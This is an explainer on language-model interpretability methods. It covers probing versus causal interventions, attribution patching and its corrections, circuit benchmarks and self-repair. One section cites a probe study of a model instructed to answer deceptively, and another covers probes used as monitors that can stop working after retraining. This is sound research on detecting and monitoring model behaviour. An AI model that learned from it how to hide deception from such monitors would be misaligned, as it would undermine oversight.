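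High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe learned the task on its own, but the model may still not use the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied this by making a property useless during training. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every pair, so it couldn't help with the decision.

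Probes on the resulting models still distinguished past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Results were similar when the probes classified the subject or object as singular or plural. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With the full training data, accuracy on tense was 75% to 84% for models that started from pretrained vectors and 60% to 63% for models that started from random ones.

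This result shows that a model can encode a property that its training task never required. The method is less useful for checking a particular language model, because the researcher has to train a new one on filtered data. Ravichander and colleagues used small pre-transformer networks with one narrow task, but a language model has to predict every kind of next word, and it would be hard to filter its training data so that tense never helped with prediction.

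Amnesic probing works on the finished model. The researcher trains a linear probe and then removes its direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The researcher repeats this with new probes until none can beat chance, then runs the rest of the model on the altered activation and checks whether its predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this method to BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words. In the tense network above, one round of removal deletes the (1, −1) direction and doesn't change the output, which correctly indicates that the network doesn't use that direction.

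Removing a property from a component is a reliable test of whether the model uses it only if the removal is complete and leaves other properties intact. If the property survives in a form that a linear probe can't read, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Refit the Probe* argues that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity, and one reason is that a second direction may carry the same property. Removal can also damage other properties. If plural subjects and past-tense verbs often occur together in the data, removing tense may damage number as well, and the output may change for that reason. Removing the same number of random directions controls for general damage, but not for damage to a correlated property.

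### Probing and intervening on the same model

Newer studies compare the two kinds of evidence directly. In *Encoding Without Influence*, Sharma and Le (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to look for demographic information in language models, and measured its influence by patching, ablation and steering (adding a direction to the activations). The information was most readable in the early layers, but its measurable influence came mostly in the later ones.

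The first half of that result isn't surprising, because the early layers are close to the words of the prompt. If the prompt states someone's religion, those layers will almost certainly encode it. But a developer who tried to reduce the model's reliance on religion by intervening at the layer where a probe worked best would probably have chosen the wrong layer.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer and found both information that a probe could read but the model didn't use, and information that the model used but a probe couldn't read. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a CLS token, whose final vector determines the answer. They trained the model to count up to ten black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. They then copied activations between images with different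 counts (activation patching).

| Tokens | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Patching changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches showing an object | Middle | Well below 90%, rising | Yes |
| Patches showing an object | Final | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token | Final | Above 90% | Yes |

The result in the second row is partly due to the architecture, because nothing at the other positions can reach the answer once the last attention step has gathered information into the CLS token. The duplicate token heads in the Mary and John circuit similarly cannot have a direct effect. The result in the third row probably occurs because later layers keep writing to the CLS token and override the patched count.

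The first row is more interesting because the object's token carried some information about the whole image, even though a probe could barely read the count from it. Huang and Chang took the activation of a single shape from an image with two shapes and used it to replace the activation of the same shape in an image with one. The model then answered "two". The information was rough, because patching often failed to restore the full count with three or four shapes. The pattern held across 20 pairs of synthetic images.

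An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* studied how Llama-3.2-3B infers a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at one position didn't transfer the task at any of the 28 layers. The paper concludes that the model spreads the task over many positions. If so, the model may well use what the probe reads, along with copies at other positions. The paper also says that probe accuracy failed to predict causal importance, but accuracy was 100% at every layer, so it couldn't have ranked the layers.

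Sometimes the model as a whole hardly uses what it encodes. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, prompted Mistral-7B with 169 demographic identities, such as Asian Hindus, and checked whether groups that answer surveys differently also have different activations. At the best attention heads, the distances between groups' survey answers and the distances between their activations correlated at up to 0.63, after correcting for having picked the best of more than a thousand locations. The correction matters because the best of 1,024 heads could reach 0.34 to 0.46 on pure noise.

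But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error. A probe on a single head came 21% to 31% closer to the real survey results than the model's own answers did, although it recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on individual questions. Because the model's output depended so little on identity, no component could have shown a large effect, so the low causal scores reflect the model's overall behaviour as much as the role of any head.

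The reverse case, a direction that matters but is hard to read, also appears in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a full probe could tell navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with 100% accuracy at every layer. Random directions in one layer averaged 82.5%. A direction with a far stronger effect on the model than any of 100 random directions of the same size reached only 54.0%. That is within the normal spread for random directions, so the direction's causal importance did not make it easier to read.

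Other comparisons are more favourable to probes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied gender-associated phrasing in prompts and found that probe accuracy peaked at layer 5, while patching had its strongest effects in layers 0 to 7. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the patching effect fell only from about 6.5 in those layers to 5.4 at layer 22. Patching an early layer can also be close to swapping the prompt, so it would have a large effect for almost any property.

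*CausalGym* (2024) provides a better test because it compares directions. On subject-verb agreement with a phrase between the two words, intervening along a probe's direction had an effect of 4.78, compared with 0.03 for a random direction and 5.81 for a direction trained to change the output. On one type of garden-path sentence, which misleads the reader at first, the better of two probes had an effect of only 3.67, compared with 21.13 for the trained direction. The probes' directions affected the output on both tasks, but on the second they produced only a small part of the effect an intervention could achieve.

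### What a probe's weights identify

Even when a probe's direction matters, its largest weights may point to the wrong components. Tiwari and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a random true statement had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a random false one. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model uses at least part of what the probe reads.

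They then split the activations into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked these by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by a gradient estimate of their influence on the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. The table shows what happened when they removed different sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
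|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe affected its score more than the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. Selecting features by both alignment and activity, as in the first row, nearly matches the effect of removing the whole direction. The probe was useful for finding causes, but its weights had to be combined with feature activity.

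These features don't simply control whether the model is honest, either. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study also covers only one model and one layer.

The weights can even depend on how the researcher trains the probe. Tiwari and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression probe with different amounts of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the Jaccard overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unpenalized version fell as low as 0.07. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also found that, for three kinds of medical error, probe directions differed from contrast directions but classified the errors about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%.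 As Joshi and colleagues point out, accuracy alone can't show which of several such directions the model uses, if any.

Targets chosen by causal scores are not always better. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) tried to reduce demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B by ablating features. They chose some features because they were active when the prompt mentioned a group, and others for their estimated influence on the output. Ablating the features chosen for influence worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions. For bias about education, ablating the features chosen for activity worked better, and ablating the others increased overall bias.

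A probe can also correct the interpretation of an intervention. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a small set of directions in three models that could steer wrong answers about arithmetic towards right ones. On new examples, a probe on these directions predicted the model's answer perfectly but was at chance on whether the sum was correct. The directions therefore represented the model's answer, which an intervention can push either way. Without the probe, the steering result could easily have been taken as evidence that they represented arithmetic truth.

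### Probes as monitors

Many uses of probes don't depend on whether the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose a bank wants a warning whenever a prompt makes an applicant's ethnicity seem relevant to a loan. A probe that reliably detects this is just as useful if later layers never use the signal. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* likewise treats probe accuracy purely as a measure of what can be decoded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns about a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. That error doesn't arise when the claim is only that the probe can detect something.

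A monitor has to pass other tests. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* used 903 synthetic prompts that mention demographic details, either as background or as subtly relevant to a decision. Its probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 on prompts from a generator that wasn't used for the training prompts, against 0.82 for a classifier that only counted words and 0.71 to 0.72 for general-purpose text embeddings. The comparison with word counts is important because the label describes the prompt, which anyone can read without looking inside the model.

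Causal evidence can still help developers judge how long a monitor will keep working. If the model doesn't use the direction a probe reads, further training can change that direction without visibly changing the model's behaviour, and the monitor may stop working unnoticed. Developers therefore need to retest the probe on fresh labelled examples after each model update.

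## How well does attribution patching match the intervention it estimates?

For attention outputs in most of the small models tested, attribution patching gives nearly the same results as activation patching. It is less reliable for MLP layers and the residual stream, where it can miss important components. Newer versions correct much of this error with little extra computation, but in a model with 7 billion parameters, even a corrected version agreed only moderately with activation patching. Activation patching can also miss components, so matching it more closely does not always produce a better circuit.

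### What activation patching measures

In the Mary and John task, suppose that the logit difference on the clean prompt is 3.5, and that it falls to 2.1 when we replace one attention head's output with its value from the corrupted prompt. The raw effect of the patch, before any scaling, is the change in score:

effect = score of patched run − score of unpatched run = 2.1 − 3.5 = −1.4

When a component raises the score on some prompt pairs and lowers it on others, these effects can cancel out in the average. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes the absolute value of each estimated effect before averaging.

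### What one patch at a time can miss

Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR gates to show that noising and denoising can find different components. The same gates, written as formulas, can also test gradient estimates. Let A and B each equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is A × B if the behaviour needs both (AND), and A + B − A × B if either is enough (OR).

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A restored |
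|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An attention head that depends on an earlier head forms the first kind of gate with it, and two heads that can replace each other form the second kind.

A patch that changes nothing is therefore easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes restoring an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output doesn't shift towards "Paris", the paper concludes that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But A carries relevant information in both gates, even though restoring it has no effect in the first.

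*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much one-at-a-time patching can miss in an idealized case. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in x and y, the changes at two patched sites. It has ten terms, and three of them (xy, x²y and xy²) are zero unless both sites change. Patching one site at a time can't detect those three terms, or 30% of the total. With five sites, 40 of the 56 terms (71.4%) involve more than one site. These figures count possible interactions, and real models may use few of them. In the paper's tests, single-site patching was never completely blind to interactions.

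We could patch components in pairs, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Even patching one component at a time takes a lot of compute when the components are small, because a model has so many of them.

### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Attribution patching avoids rerunning the model for each component by treating the score as a linear function of that component's activation. Write a for the activation on the clean prompt, a′ for its value on the corrupted prompt, and L(a) for the score. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

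L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

where ∇L(a) is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each value in a changes. Moving L(a) to the other side gives an estimate of the patching effect:

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The activation difference is (−2, 2), so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.2) = −1.4. If the rest of the model were linear, the estimate would equal the exact effect.

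Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, to get the activations, and one backward pass to get the gradients for all components. Exact patching needs an extra forward pass for each component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so exact patching would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single prompt pair.

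Researchers also apply the method to edges, the connections between components. A later component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so patching one edge changes that input by (a′ − a). Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies this change by the gradient at the later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

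On the two toy gates, the gradient-based estimate exactly equals the effect of corrupting A. At the clean values, the gradient for A is B = 1 in the first gate and 1 − B = 0 in the second, so the estimates are −1 and 0. Even a perfect estimate therefore misses any redundant component that exact patching misses.

### Saturation and cancellation

The linear approximation fails badly when the score is flat near the clean value but not further away. For example, if the score is σ(10a), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, moving a from 1 to 0 lowers the score by about 0.5, but the linear estimate of that drop, using the gradient at a = 1, is only about 0.00045.

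- The true change is σ(0) − σ(10) = 0.5 − 0.99995, or about −0.5.
- The gradient at a = 1 is 10 × σ(10) × (1 − σ(10)), or about 0.0005, so the estimate is about −0.0005.

The estimate is roughly a thousand times too small, so the component would look irrelevant. In the restoring direction, the estimate is five times too large. The gradient at a = 0 gives an estimate of 2.5, but the true change is 0.5.

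Kramár and colleagues found this problem, called saturation, in attention heads. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token is on the flat part of the softmax function. A small change to its inputs barely changes its attention, but a patch may shift that attention to another token.

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects partly cancel, because a small error in either one can bring the estimated total to zero. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.

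Both problems can cause attribution patching to miss components that matter. Kramár and colleagues worry less about false positives, because a researcher can patch the highest-ranked components exactly and discard those that turn out not to matter. This check does not catch important components that were ranked too low to be tested.

### The repairs

Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP\*, makes one change for each problem. To handle saturation, it computes the head's exact attention weights after the patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the sigmoid example, this means computing the drop from 0.99995 to 0.5 directly.

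AtP\* handles cancellation with a procedure called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimate, and averages the absolute values of the results. Suppose the component in the cancellation example belongs to a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 gives an estimate of 1.0, and blocking any other layer gives 0. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, one less than the number of layers, and gets 0.09. This is still below the true effect of 0.2, but the component no longer looks irrelevant.

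Cancellation between direct and indirect effects explains only some of the components that GradDrop recovered. Of the three neurons whose rankings Kramár and colleagues highlight, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from such cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

Hanna and colleagues addressed saturation by combining EAP with integrated gradients, a method they call EAP-IG. They blend the word vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients instead of using a single one. They found that five steps were enough in practice.

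Five steps can still give a coarse estimate. In the sigmoid example, Hanna and colleagues' formula evaluates the gradient at a = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and gives −0.25. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes the corrupted end of the path instead of the clean end, and gives −0.75. The true value is −0.5. Both estimates are much closer to it than −0.0005, and with 50 steps the first formula gives −0.475.

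EAP-IG also changes what the score measures, because all the components move together along the path. In both toy gates, the average gradient for A is 0.5, so A and B each get −0.5. Exact patching gives each −1 in one gate and 0 in the other. EAP-IG therefore gives nonzero scores to redundant components that exact patching scores at 0. This helps in finding a circuit but makes the score a worse estimate of the effect of a single patch.

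Relevance patching (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output. The coefficients come from simplified rules for each kind of layer. For example, GPT-2's activation function multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, but the relevance rule treats this factor as a constant.

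At x = −0.75 the factor is 0.227 and the function is almost flat. If x moves to 0, the output rises by 0.17. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.0006, while the relevance rule predicts 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. The rule is exact here because x moves to zero. If x moved to 1 instead, the rule would predict a rise of 0.40, but the true rise would be 1.01.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Problem addressed |
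|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2 forward, plus 1 for each component | – |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Cost |
| AtP\*, recomputed attention | Adds less than 2 forward | Saturated attention |
| AtP\*, GradDrop | Adds 1 backward for each layer | Cancellation |
| EAP-IG | About 5 times attribution patching | Saturation anywhere on the path |
| Relevance patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Unreliable gradients in MLP and rescaling steps |

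### Agreement with exact patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give the most direct comparison. They used 100 prompt pairs from the Mary and John task, swapping the two names' roles in the corrupted prompts, and measured how well the estimated effects correlated with the exact ones. They tested eight models, including these four.

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
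|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attribution | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 small | Relevance | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | Attribution | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 large | Relevance | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | Attribution | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemma2-2B | Relevance | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | Relevance | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

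For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, attribution patching was practically useless. This is partly because the first MLP layer in GPT-2 acts almost as an extension of the word vectors, and linear estimates handle it badly. Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, warned that it would work worse for large components, and the low correlations for the residual stream are consistent with that. Patching the whole stream is a bigger change than patching one neuron, and the rescaling steps that follow are not linear.

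Relevance patching was much better for most models, but Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight, is a concern. Its correlation of 0.62 leaves more than 60% of the variation in exact effects unexplained, though one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause. Correlation is also a lenient measure, because estimates that were all a tenth of the exact effects would still correlate perfectly with them.

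Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes a researcher needs to find the components with the largest true effects, using Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Ranking components by attribution patching and then checking them with the actual intervention took fewer passes than most other approaches they tried, including patching random groups. Only AtP\* took fewer. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text. They compared rankings, but didn't measure how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones.

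They also propose a check for components the ranking misses. The researcher patches random groups of the lower-ranked components and compares the groups that include a given component with those that don't. This puts an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any missed component. The check assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up, which is false for redundant components.

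Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching of edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG did better among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

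### Which scores make better circuits?

Researchers often use attribution patching scores to choose a circuit, and then they care more about the circuit's faithfulness than about agreement with exact patching. On the Mary and John task, Hanna and colleagues' circuits from exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. It had underweighted the edge from the word vectors to the first MLP layer, which the behaviour depends on.

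On a task where the model names a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"), a version of EAP-IG produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit might score well partly because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, separates these two goals. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit as

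f = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

and measures it for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so it rewards circuits that perform the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalizes a circuit for doing better than the full model as well as for doing worse. The best CMD is 0.

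| Method | GPT-2 small, names task | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names task | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

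These are CMD scores. One entry is missing because exact patching would have taken too long. EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, although plain EAP beat it on the hard science questions. Circuits made of whole components did much worse, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

Exact patching did far worse than its own approximations on Qwen. It also did badly on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. They scored each method on how well it ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance. Exact patching scored 0.28, EAP 0.73, and the best version of EAP-IG 0.81.

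Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because they could only run it on fewer examples. That could explain the Qwen results, but too few examples should push a ranking towards 0.5, not well below it. They also note that exact patching tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The toy gates illustrate this and suggest why EAP-IG could do better, but they don't explain why plain EAP also did better, since it misses redundant edges just as exact patching does. A method that adjusts many edges at once wasn't the top performer either.

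*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of three attribution methods and a pruning method. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the team's circuits had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, which is possible when they exclude components that make the right answer less likely, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10.

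Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This method gave some of the lowest (best) CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested the methods on a less artificial behaviour, anchoring, which is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They gave models 100 numerical questions, each with nine answer options. A sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained either a low or a high number. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number. The score was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option matching the irrelevant number.

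| Model | Low number, EAP | Low number, EAP-IG | High number, EAP | High number, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.862 | 0.962 | 0.844 | 0.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.840 | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.953 |

These are CPR scores, with each faithfulness value limited to the range 0 to 1. EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of the eight comparisons. EAP's score fell in every case after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), while EAP-IG's stayed above 0.91. One possible reason for the drop is that the irrelevant number had a larger effect on the tuned models, and linear estimates like EAP's are usually least accurate for large changes. Compared with the base models, the number changed the logit difference about three times as much in tuned Qwen and more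 than four times as much in tuned Llama.

A method can score high even when its small circuits are poor, because the area covers circuits of every size up to the full model. Circuits with at most 5% of the edges take up only a twentieth of that range. For the tuned Llama model with the low number, EAP-IG scored 0.915, but its circuit with 5% of the edges had a faithfulness of only 0.408. A researcher who wants a short list of components should look at the faithfulness of circuits that small.

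### How the corruption and the measure change exact patching

For the Mary and John sentence, different corrupted prompts lead to quite different searches, according to Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can find |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Components that track which name is the indirect object, or its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | Components that track which name it is, but not its position |
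| Mary and John … Alice | Components that detect whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All components that deal with the names |

The choice also changes the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. If the clean logit difference is 3.5, repeating "Mary" gives about −3.5, while using a third name leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the difference is near 0. A patch that lowers the score by 1.4 removes 20% of the gap in the first case and 40% in the second. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped the roles of the two names, while Hanna and colleagues used a third name, so their results on this task are not directly comparable.

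Some studies of factual recall corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its word vectors, which avoids having to write a second prompt. The results depend heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by Zhang and Nanda that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model could still give the right answer. When that happens, restoring a component reveals nothing about its role, because the noise did not disrupt the behaviour.

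The estimates also depend on what replaces an activation. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP) for the names task in GPT-2 small had a circuit-model distance (CMD) of 0.03 when the replacement values came from a matched prompt and 0.29 when they were averages. The benchmark also used matched prompts to test the circuits, which favoured the first method.

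The choice of output measure can change which layer appears to be responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumped at around layer 15. Its probability jumped at around layer 17, but the logit difference rose only modestly there, so looking only at the probability would overstate that layer's importance. After layer 17 the log probability hardly changed, because the model was already almost certain.

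Researchers can avoid choosing particular answers by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions for all tokens differ from the original ones. Ordinary attribution patching can't use it, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores zero. EAP-IG can use it because most of its gradients come from blended prompts. With KL divergence, Hanna and colleagues no longer found the large gap between EAP-IG and exact patching on the Mary and John task.

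All of these versions still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out for EAP and EAP-IG. Such prompts are easy to write for templated sentences and much harder to write for ordinary failures. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes on standard benchmarks, including agent tasks with prompts averaging about 12,000 tokens. They used a relevance method that needs no corrupted prompt, only a wrong token and a better alternative, but they found usable token pairs for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Their criteria were strict, since the alternative had to put the model back on a correct path. Without such a pair, however, it is unclear which difference the method should explain.

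## Why can removing an important component change so little?

When a researcher removes a component, later parts of the model receive different input and produce different output. These changes often offset part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. In published experiments, the average repair ranges from about a quarter of the lost contribution to more than all of it, so a component can be important even if removing it has little effect. Researchers disagree about whether removal activates dormant components or only changes the relative contributions of components that were already active.

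### How researchers found it

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking that they hadn't missed any name mover heads in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three name movers together, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now writing the correct name to the output. The team picked the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads had resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one had followed the subjects of clauses.

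Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours models that can work without any one part. But McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

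McGrath and colleagues gave their model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer and the total effect of ablating that layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

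To find out why removing a component can change so little, "The Hydra Effect" ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effects of the others again. When attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 added much more to the top answer's score than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Several late MLP layers lower the top answer's score in the intact model, and they lowered it less once attention layer 18 was gone.

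At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more of the repair when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLP layers.

### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

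self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

where both changes concern the correct next token. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that token's logit directly. Resample ablation brings this contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

They tested models from several families, using a million tokens of text for the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that the average describes few individual cases. On some tokens, the prediction improved after the ablation. One head in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to how much the logit changed when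 they removed the head.

The formula only detects repair of a head's direct effect on the output. The duplicate token heads in the Mary and John circuit, for example, have a direct effect of zero. If ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1, the formula gives −1, even if later components prevented a drop of 2.

### Where the repair comes from

Some repair happens because a component stops lowering the answer's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that make the right name less likely. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect on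 ordinary text.

In the Mary and John task, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Removing the name movers leaves head 10.7 with much less to suppress, and the weaker suppression offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied 39% of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads also contributed, through a different mechanism.

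Rushing and Nanda found a similar process in MLP neurons and called it anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

On any one token, a few neurons often do much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

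The final rescaling step can produce self-repair without any later component. Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. A head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

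change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

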